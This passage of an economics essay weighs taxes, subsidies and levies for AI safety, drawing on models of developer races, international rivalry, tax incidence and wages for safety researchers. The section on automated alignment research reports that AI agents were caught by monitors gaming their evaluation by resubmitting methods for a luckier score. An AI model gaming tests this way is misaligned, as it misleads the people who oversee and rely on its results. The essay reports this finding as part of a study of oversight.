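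All these results come from solving the model for many sets of parameter values, without a general proof, and they assume a fixed number of developers. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. He expects better results from payments with conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. An oversight subsidy is closer to a conditional payment than to cheap computing, although a developer short of money could still use the savings to catch up.

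### Slowing the careless or speeding up the careful

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the theoretical support for rewards. In its model, developers race towards a large prize and choose in each round whether to take precautions. Skipping them saves money and time. If an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, developers will choose safety without incentives when the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent. Below 33 percent, skipping precautions is better even for the group. Between those figures, developers skip precautions even though taking them would be better for the group.

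Punishment slows the unsafe developers, which helps when the risk is in the middle range but holds back useful innovation when it is low. Rewards speed up the safe developers without that drawback. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise warns that unconditional sanctions can reduce welfare in a short race.

This is weak evidence for subsidizing safety to prevent catastrophe. In the model, rival developers rather than a government provide the rewards and punishments, which might mean sharing staff and knowledge or refusing to cooperate. A disaster also harms only the developer that took the risk. If it harmed everyone, skipping precautions would benefit society in fewer cases, and a tax would be less likely to deter risk-taking that is good for society.

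### The number of developers

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

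When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below this critical number and raises it when the number is above. General financial support could therefore make a concentrated industry safer and a crowded one more dangerous, while a tax on resources would do the reverse. Dziuda says the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a cautious public project, which could encourage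 private firms to slow down.

A safety subsidy alone fits this advice badly because it raises profits and so can attract new developers. A license fee would help keep them out, but it would also protect the established companies from competition. Nobody knows whether today's handful of leading developers is above or below the critical number.

### When firms hold back by themselves

Rivals may sometimes slow down without a tax or subsidy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

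When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its plan alone. In between, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In a numerical example, faster safety research lowers both boundaries. Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, the firms can sustain a slower pace only if the risk rate is at least 0.5, and racing remains an equilibrium up to a rate of 1. If safety advances at three quarters of that speed, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a risk rate of 0.4, the faster safety research makes restraint possible where the firms would otherwise have raced.

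This result favors a subsidy for shared safety research, although Fudenberg and Koh analyze neither a tax nor a subsidy. The result is less encouraging if the risk starts near zero and grows gradually as capabilities pull ahead of safety, because racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development.

Their model also offers some support for a tax. They note that firms would hold back more readily if they counted society's losses as well as their own. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced, so even a small charge for racing could persuade it to slow down. But hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A tax collected only when a developer releases a system would not discourage firms from building such a lead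 in secret.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is much more pessimistic. Suppose the first developer to deploy AGI wins everything, and deployment carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each developer $1 trillion. A developer that deploys first expects to lose $100 billion. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it expects to lose the same $100 billion and wins nothing. Because the expected loss is the same either way, the catastrophe doesn't affect the developer's choice, and it wouldn't even if it were ten times as large.

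Tan's remedies are to hold the developer that deploys liable and to share the prize so that coming second is less disastrous. An ex-ante tax would create the same difference in payoff between deploying and waiting as liability does, and a government could collect it before a catastrophe. Paying both developers the same subsidy would leave the advantage of going first unchanged.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when a developer waits. In Tan's model, waiting only lets a rival cause the same danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger for a time, and its rival may prefer to pause too. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation when the expected harm from a disaster exceeded the advantage of going first, and attributes the difference to timing, since the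 players in that model choose before the race has begun.

### How much of the race is about winning

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why laboratories develop AI too fast. Each laboratory bears only part of the risk it adds, and laboratories compete for commercial leadership because one that arrives earlier takes business from its rivals.

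The model has three laboratories and covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates from data. A common rule that maximized the laboratories' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

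Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a laboratory will accept it. He expresses risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk in each month. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing laboratory requires about 0.083, of which 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from the risk it ignores, and 0.075 from competition.

Gan doesn't model a tax or a subsidy, but several of the cases closely resemble one. The table pairs them with the nearest policy.

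| Case | Nearest policy | Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | Research subsidy | 61% | 66% |
| One laboratory adopts the common pace | Voluntary pledge | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| Every laboratory spends 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% | Large oversight subsidy | 75% | 54% |
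| The winner's prize shrinks by two thirds | Tax on the prize | 8% | 49% |
| Each laboratory counts all the risk it adds for the three of them | Tax on harm to rivals | 3% | 33% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | Binding limit on speed | 0.06% | 6% |

The safety subsidies reduce the chance of catastrophe, but laboratories offset part of the reduction by racing faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent if laboratories kept their old speed, but only to 66 percent because they speed up.

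A tax on harm does better because it makes delay more attractive. The tax in the table covers only the other laboratories' losses. If the public had ten times as much at stake as the three laboratories combined, Gan's equations imply that a tax covering everyone's losses would slow the race to the same pace as the common rule. The government would still have to measure the risk, and the laboratories would have to be able to pay the tax.

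An ordinary profit tax would not slow this race. If a government took half of each laboratory's profit, the plan that earned the most before the tax would still earn the most after it. Sanders's stock tax would not slow the race by itself either. To slow it, a tax would have to take a larger share from the winner than from the others.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half their computing on research, so the speed of the race is an assumption of the model rather than a prediction. The relative importance of the two motives, the contest and ignored risk, also depends on the level of risk. At a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains about 65 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two motives. At a 25 percent chance, the contest explains 44 percent and ignored risk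 explains more than half.

### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on speed.

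In the model, it therefore doesn't slow the race. Its audits might lead laboratories to do more or better safety work, but they wouldn't reduce what those laboratories gain from arriving first. A public subsidy for the auditors would have the same limit. If one laboratory went further and slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall 27 percent as much as it would under a rule for all three.

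A common rule could also conflict with competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to slow down. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices. A tax set by Congress would largely avoid this problem, because each company would decide separately how to respond.

### Development abroad

A national tax doesn't cover training runs abroad, even though a catastrophe they cause could cross borders. If a developer would owe $5 billion in tax on a training run at home and could move the run abroad for $2 billion, it would save $3 billion by moving. The home country would lose the tax revenue and the jobs, and its people would still be in danger. Jensen and colleagues make the related point that governments have an incentive to regulate too little so that their own companies can compete.

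A subsidy for oversight work done within a country gives developers a reason to stay there, but it can also fund a faster race. If a developer already spends $1 billion a year on oversight, a 50 percent subsidy frees $500 million, which it can spend on more processors for training. A rival government may then match the subsidy, which would give developers in both countries more money without extending either side's lead.

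A national tax can shift the race abroad even if no developers move. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader can therefore delay for a limited time without losing its lead. But if a permanent tax made the leader progress more slowly than the follower could through its own research, the leader would eventually fall behind unless it finished first.

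The timing of the delay matters too. In the model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country's developers safer but increases global risk, because it slows them most near the end, when catching up would give the follower very capable systems. Gan doesn't study a tax, but one on expected harm would probably have similar timing, because it would be highest for the most dangerous systems. A subsidy for security could reduce this problem by making the leader's discoveries harder to steal.

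### Rivalry with China

Supporters of rewards often argue that it is too risky for the United States to tax its own developers while China keeps developing AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which disputes this reasoning, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow frontier AI development but, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), accepts that democracies can do so only within limits because of a perceived need to stay ahead of China.

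On this view, a subsidy has the advantage of paying for safety without directly slowing American companies. It may also preserve time for caution later by helping them stay ahead, since a country with a one-year lead can spend six months on tests and still be in front.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing itself makes catastrophe more likely and safety research less likely to work. Gan's figures give an idea of how large the effect could be. In that model, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. If subsidies on both sides brought a given level of capability forward by six months, safety researchers would have half a year less to work before it arrived, and the hazard at that level would be about two thirds higher. The additional oversight would have to offset this increase before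 it produced any net benefit.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A report from the research organization RAND sets out two views on whether an economic lead would last. The first is that an early lead will shrink if rivals can invest and imitate, as leads in earlier technologies did. The second is that AGI might be different enough to let the leader stay ahead permanently. The first view makes a modest tax easier to defend, because a country would lose less by reaching AGI second.

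Han and colleagues warn that people who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety for fear of missing out, even if nobody is racing them. A government that justifies its safety subsidies as a way to beat China could encourage this fear in both countries.

Rivalry is a strong argument against a large, permanent tax in one country. It is a weaker argument against a small charge or a temporary delay that uses up part of an existing lead, and it doesn't show that a subsidy is harmless. A subsidy restricted to safety research that both countries can use seems least likely to intensify the race, though even that may lead developers to go faster because they feel safer.

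### Charges at the border and credits for buyers

A government could tax AI systems where companies sell them instead of where they train them. The European Union does something similar for carbon, charging importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them. Suppose a developer could avoid a $5 billion tax by moving abroad but earns $20 billion a year in profit from American customers. If it had to pay the same tax to keep selling to them, it would gain nothing by leaving.

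Such a charge would also apply to foreign developers, so domestic companies would not lose customers at home to untaxed rivals. But it would not affect systems sold only in other countries, used by a foreign military, or kept inside the company that developed them. It would also miss foreign models that anyone can download for free, since there would be no purchase to tax. American officials would find it hard to assess the risk of a system trained in China without access to the developer's records, and a charge based on guesswork could quickly lead to an ordinary trade dispute.

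Tax credits for customers who buy certified systems have the same reach and gaps. Unlike a subsidy for oversight, they could ease the race between developers, because they make safety help a developer win customers. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, they reduce the conflict between safety and commercial performance. But the credits would also increase the reward for being first to sell a certified system, so developers might race to pass the test.

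### A tax that rivals agree on

If several countries charged the same tax, developers would gain much less by moving, and each country could slow its own companies without giving the others an advantage. Each government could keep the revenue it collected. None of the models described here includes such a tax, but Gan analyzes a joint pause, which raises many of the same problems.

In that model, both countries gain from a pause, yet each would also gain by secretly continuing. The agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. That condition becomes harder to meet over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, it can last 25.5 months, and if monitoring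 costs half as much, 31.8 months. Subsidies for safety research and for better ways of checking data centers could therefore help sustain a joint tax. A tax on new processors might also help by slowing the growth of computing power.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. But rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

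A joint tax would need even wider inspections than a pause, because inspectors would have to examine the government's budget as well as the developer's data centers. A government could openly collect $5 billion from a developer and then return it through cheap electricity, military contracts or a generous research credit. The developer would then have as much money for racing as before. If the refund also grew with the tax, the developer would have no reason to reduce its risk either.

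## Who ends up paying for safety?

The company that pays a tax may not bear its cost. A developer can recover a tax from its customers through higher prices, and a subsidy can go to the developer's staff as higher pay. Economists call this division of a cost or benefit its incidence. The alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned and supervised AI system, also has an incidence. If a developer avoids this cost by skipping oversight, other people bear an uninsured risk.

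### Four ways to divide the bill

The earlier example, in which a developer bears a ninth of the expected harm, gives a first idea of who pays. The table divides each outcome between the developer and the public, before any change in prices or pay. Figures are rounded and in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Developer's payoff | Expected harm to the public | Public budget | Public's net position |
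|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 | −51.6 |
| Tax on risk | 23.5 | 16.0 | +16.0 | 0 |
| Subsidy from general revenue | 56.2 | 17.5 | −16.6 | −34.2 |
| Subsidy funded by a levy on the developer's scale | 38.6 | 16.0 | +0.9 | −15.1 |

With no policy, the public pays nothing but bears $51.6 billion of expected harm. A subsidy costs taxpayers $16.6 billion but reduces the expected harm so much that the public is still $17.4 billion better off than with no policy. The developer also gains $7.8 billion. Only the tax leaves the public no worse off, on average, than if the developer had never existed. If the $16 billion of expected harm that remains under the tax is a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $16 trillion, the public will almost certainly gain, but in a disaster the tax revenue would cover a thousandth of the loss.

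The "developer" in the table stands for shareholders, staff, suppliers and customers. How much each group pays depends largely on how easily it can go elsewhere.

### Who pays a charge on tokens

Take a charge of $1 on every million tokens that developers sell. The customers' share depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which developers cut the amount they offer when they receive 1 percent less for it. For a small charge in a competitive market,

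*buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers pay 75 cents of a $1 charge and developers pay the other 25 cents. If the price was $10 before the charge, buyers now pay $10.75, which is 7.5 percent more, so they buy 7.5 percent fewer tokens. Developers keep $9.75, which is 2.5 percent less, so with an elasticity of 3 they also offer 7.5 percent fewer. Under any other split, developers would offer more or fewer tokens than buyers wanted. The split is the same whether the law collects the charge from developers or buyers.

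The supply elasticity of 3 is only an assumption, but there is some evidence on demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary estimates of the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models that are just above one.

Developers would probably bear more of the charge at first than later, because they already own their data centers and would rather run them at a lower margin than leave them idle. If the elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is 0.25 in the first months, buyers pay 20 cents of each dollar charged. Over several years, investors can invest elsewhere instead of replacing old processors. If the elasticity of supply rises to 9 as a result, buyers pay 90 cents.

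A charge on only some AI systems is harder to pass on to customers. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models were 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. If a tax applied only to certain closed models and their customers could easily switch, demand for those models might have an elasticity of 6. Buyers would then pay 33 cents of each dollar of tax.

The formula assumes that no seller is large enough to set its own price, which is doubtful for the most capable systems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's prices had been nearly double OpenAI's all year. It quoted the view that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", although this advantage was shrinking as OpenAI won customers with lower prices.

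Market power can reduce or increase the customers' share, depending on the shape of demand. A monopolist whose tokens all cost the same to produce passes on half of the charge if its demand curve is a straight line, whereas competing sellers with the same costs would pass on all of it. But if the demand elasticity is 2 at every price, the monopolist sets its price at twice its cost, so a $1 charge raises the price by $2 and customers pay more in higher prices than the government collects.

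A one-off tax on releasing a system, by contrast, doesn't change the cost of producing each additional token, so a developer that has paid it has no new reason to raise prices. But the tax may lead some developers not to release their systems, and the remaining ones could then charge more because they would have fewer rivals.

### When a higher price is part of the remedy

Faivre and Cen argue that a corrective tax can work even if customers pay most of it, because such taxes often work by raising prices, which reduces demand for the harmful activity. In the example, customers buy 7.5 percent fewer tokens, so harm also falls by 7.5 percent if it is proportional to use.

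A tax on expected harm would also affect which system customers choose. Suppose the tax is $2 per million tokens for a risky system and 40 cents for a safer one, and both developers pass three quarters of it on to customers. The risky system's price rises by $1.50 and the safer one's by 30 cents. The safer system then costs $1.20 less per million tokens relative to the risky one than it did before the tax, which gives even customers who don't care about the safety of strangers a reason to choose it.

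Higher prices do little to reduce harm that happens before a sale. Faivre and Cen recommend charging for such harm close to its source, especially if it is hard to reverse. Their example is the unrestricted release of an advanced model without safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face is another example, since customers had no part in the test that caused it.

Some customers would also lose access to useful systems. Irwin and colleagues worry that a token tax could price out people on tight budgets and widen the digital divide. They would tax only final consumption and exempt tokens that businesses buy, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. That exemption makes sense for a tax meant to raise revenue, but it would be a mistake for a tax on catastrophic risk, because selling a dangerous system to businesses doesn't make it safer.

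### Subsidies that turn into pay

Customers can share in a subsidy too. If the government paid developers $1 towards monitoring each million tokens, the price per million tokens would fall by 75 cents, given the same elasticities. A developer could keep more of the subsidy if it paid for a single test before release. But part of either subsidy may go to the people who do the monitoring and testing.

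Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined this problem in ordinary research. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists grows little when wages rise. Goolsbee found that government research spending significantly raised those wages, and concluded that conventional estimates of its effectiveness might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Employers that received no public money also had to pay scientists more, so they did less research of their own.

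Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explains the problem with the equation *E = N × w*. Research spending (*E*) is the number of researchers (*N*) times their average wage (*w*), so spending can rise without adding researchers. Romer cites Goolsbee's estimates for the American defense build-up of 1980–84, when an 11 percent rise in federal research spending relative to GDP raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. If a budget for physicists rises by 11 percent and their pay by 6.2 percent, it buys only about 4.5 percent more of their time.

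Romer separates this problem from additionality. A tax credit could lead a developer to spend an extra dollar on safety for every dollar of public money, without any relabelling, and still produce no more safety research if the whole increase went to higher salaries for its existing staff.

The share of a hiring subsidy that goes into higher pay is the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities. Suppose the government pays $90,000 a year towards each safety researcher's salary, and the developers' demand for researchers has an elasticity of 1. If the supply elasticity is 0.5, pay rises by $60,000 and the developer saves $30,000 per researcher. If the supply elasticity is 2, pay rises by $30,000 and the developer saves $60,000.

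The supply of people who can recognize a new kind of deception is probably close to fixed in the short run, since a doctorate takes four to eight years, as Romer notes. But safety teams can also recruit engineers who would otherwise build more powerful systems, as Anthropic did when it moved about 150 of them to safety work in August 2026. So the supply of labor to safety work is more elastic than the supply of AI engineers as a whole. Goolsbee's finding probably holds more strongly for experienced safety researchers than for programmers who can learn to build monitoring tools.

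Higher pay transfers money to researchers rather than making society poorer, and it may attract more people in time. But it makes safety work more expensive for universities, nonprofits and the government's own testers. Romer would increase the supply of researchers directly through training grants and fellowships. Immigration can also help. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of foreigners earning American doctorates in science and engineering doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number of citizens earning them rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

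### Can computing replace scarce researchers?

Romer argues that if a government wants more of an input that is easy to expand, such as computers, it should subsidize that input directly instead of paying part of everybody's salary. This advice matters more if AI systems can do some of the work of safety researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic and its fellowship program. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in smaller AI models, including deception, flattery and the disclosure of private information. Five agents worked on each fault. They surveyed earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the test results to plan their next attempt.

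The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors that trained the models, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a report on an April experiment, put the cost at $22 per agent-hour with training included, about a seventh of $150.

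Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours devising their own methods. Their methods covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

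This is good evidence that more computing can produce more safety research of one kind, correcting faults that existing tests can measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. Failures that could lead to a catastrophe may well be among them. Results from larger commercial models are mixed. In April, the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4. In August, an agent closed 65 percent of the gap between an early version of Opus 4.8 and a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The comparison covered only the same ten faults.

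The agents also need supervision. Monitors caught them cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts in the August study, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, so a developer might wrongly believe that its system was safe.

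If people have to check the agents' work, cheap agents will make those people more valuable. Suppose an agent runs for 24 hours at $4 an hour and produces ten findings, and an expert needs three hours at $150 an hour to check each one. The agent costs $96 and the checking costs $4,500. A subsidy for the whole process would go almost entirely to the experts, whose pay would rise if they were scarce. Anthropic expects that evaluating results, rather than generating ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

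A subsidy for computing could also end up with the companies that make processors. *Investment Subsidies and Wages in Capital Goods Industries* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that much of the benefit of investment subsidies went to equipment suppliers and their employees. This is a serious objection to a general subsidy for AI computing but a weaker one to a subsidy for oversight alone. If oversight uses 5 percent of all processors, increasing that use by a fifth adds only 1 percent to total demand, which should have little effect on processor prices.

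### The cost of raising public money

A subsidy from general revenue costs society more than the government pays out. Korinek and Lockwood note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that advanced economies raise most of their revenue from labor income, and taxes on labor discourage some work. The marginal cost of public funds is the total cost to society of raising one more dollar through such taxes. If it is $1.30, a subsidy must do at least $1.30 of good per dollar spent to be worthwhile.

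At that illustrative rate, raising $16.6 billion for the subsidy in the table would cost society another $5 billion, reducing the subsidy's net social value from $22 billion to about $17 billion. The tax on risk raises $16 billion, and if the government used it to reduce taxes on wages, society would gain $4.8 billion. The tax's net value would rise from $23.5 billion to $28.3 billion, so its advantage over the subsidy would grow from $1.5 billion to about $11 billion. The real difference would be smaller, because a tax on AI also raises prices. Wages would buy slightly less, which would discourage some work, as taxes on wages do.

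Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing harms and rents. Taxing harms can make the economy more efficient. Rents are returns above what it takes to attract an investment, so taxing a pure rent does not discourage the investment, and a developer has no reason to pass the tax on. But they caution that high profits may only be a reward for taking risks, because investors in one successful AI laboratory may have lost money on several that failed.

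They also show that as capital takes a larger share of income, the revenue a government can raise from labor shrinks towards zero relative to the economy. If AI replaced many workers, a safety subsidy funded from general revenue could run short of money just as AI systems became more powerful. Until then, workers' taxes would help pay to supervise the systems replacing them.

### Levies that pay for oversight

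A levy on developers can fund oversight without raising taxes on wages. Faivre and Cen argue that it would provide steadier funding than annual budgets, which depend on political priorities. They report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has requested $73 million for its AI work in fiscal 2027, including an expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A levy of about 0.1 percent on OpenAI's reported annualized revenue of $70 billion would cover the entire request.

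Unless the law earmarks the money from an AI levy for safety, Congress could spend it on something else. The United States already earmarks fuel taxes for highways. But earmarked revenue may not match the need. A levy on risk would bring in less as AI systems became safer, even if they stayed safe only because of expensive oversight. A levy on AI companies' revenue would be steadier, but the agency that depended on it would have a reason to want the industry to grow.

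A levy can also fund subsidies to developers. Suppose two developers each have $10 billion in sales and pay a 2 percent levy of $200 million. One spends $100 million on oversight and the other spends $500 million. If the government returns the $400 million in proportion to oversight spending, the first receives about $67 million and the second about $333 million. The developer that spent less on oversight has in effect paid its rival about $133 million, at no cost to taxpayers.

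### Who ought to pay

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a danger should pay to prevent it and for any harm it does. Applied to AI, the principle supports taxes and levies on developers, even if customers end up paying part of the cost. The opposing view is that safety, like a lighthouse or an army, benefits everyone, so everyone should contribute according to their means.

The two sides compare safe AI with different alternatives. A well-supervised system benefits everyone if the alternative is unsafe AI, but if the alternative is no AI, the supervision gives outsiders nothing they didn't already have. Similarly, if a man asks his neighbors to help pay for a fence around his tiger, the fence would make them safer, though still less safe than they were before he bought the tiger.

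Supporters of shared funding can answer that AI, unlike a tiger, may bring those neighbors new medicines and cheaper services. This is a good argument for helping to pay for AI's benefits but a weaker one for paying a developer's safety bill, because customers already pay for many of the benefits, and people who receive few of them would still be exposed to the danger.

The polluter-pays principle can conflict with the idea that richer people should pay more. A charge per token is the same for a student as for a bank, while a progressive income tax takes a larger share from people with higher incomes. For this reason, someone who blamed developers for the risk could still prefer to fund oversight from income tax. But that arrangement raised the developer's profit in the earlier table, and many of the taxpayers funding it would own no shares in the company.

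Shared funding is easiest to justify for published research, which also helps foreign developers that a domestic levy can't reach. It is much harder to justify for reviewers who check one company's product.

### People who neither pay nor vote

Catastrophic risk affects people in other countries and, as Faivre and Cen point out, future generations. Neither group can vote for the government that taxes or subsidizes the developer.

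Under the earlier calculation, the developer of an AI system with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all Americans would owe $34 billion. If the system put everyone else in the same danger and the government valued every life equally, the developer would owe about $820 billion. An American government that counted only its own citizens would leave out roughly 96 percent of the expected deaths, because only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States.

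Foreign customers might still pay part of the tax. If they bought half of all tokens and buyers everywhere paid 75 cents of each dollar of tax, foreign customers would contribute 37.5 cents of every dollar the US government collected. Irwin and colleagues would instead collect a token tax where people use the AI, so that countries without their own developers would share the revenue. This is fairer to customers, but each country's share would still depend on how much its people use AI rather than how much danger they face. An engineered pandemic could kill a farmer in a country that hardly uses AI as easily as a programmer in California, yet the farmer's government would receive almost nothing.

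Future people can pay for safety only if today's government borrows the money. Arguably they should, because they have the most to gain from humanity's survival. Under the polluter-pays principle, however, people alive today should pay, because they would be the ones creating the danger and profiting from AI.

Jones's scenarios suggest that voters don't need to be generous to support some of this spending. But voters who cared only about themselves wouldn't support spending more once another dollar spent on safety was worth less than a dollar to them, even if it was worth much more to people born later.
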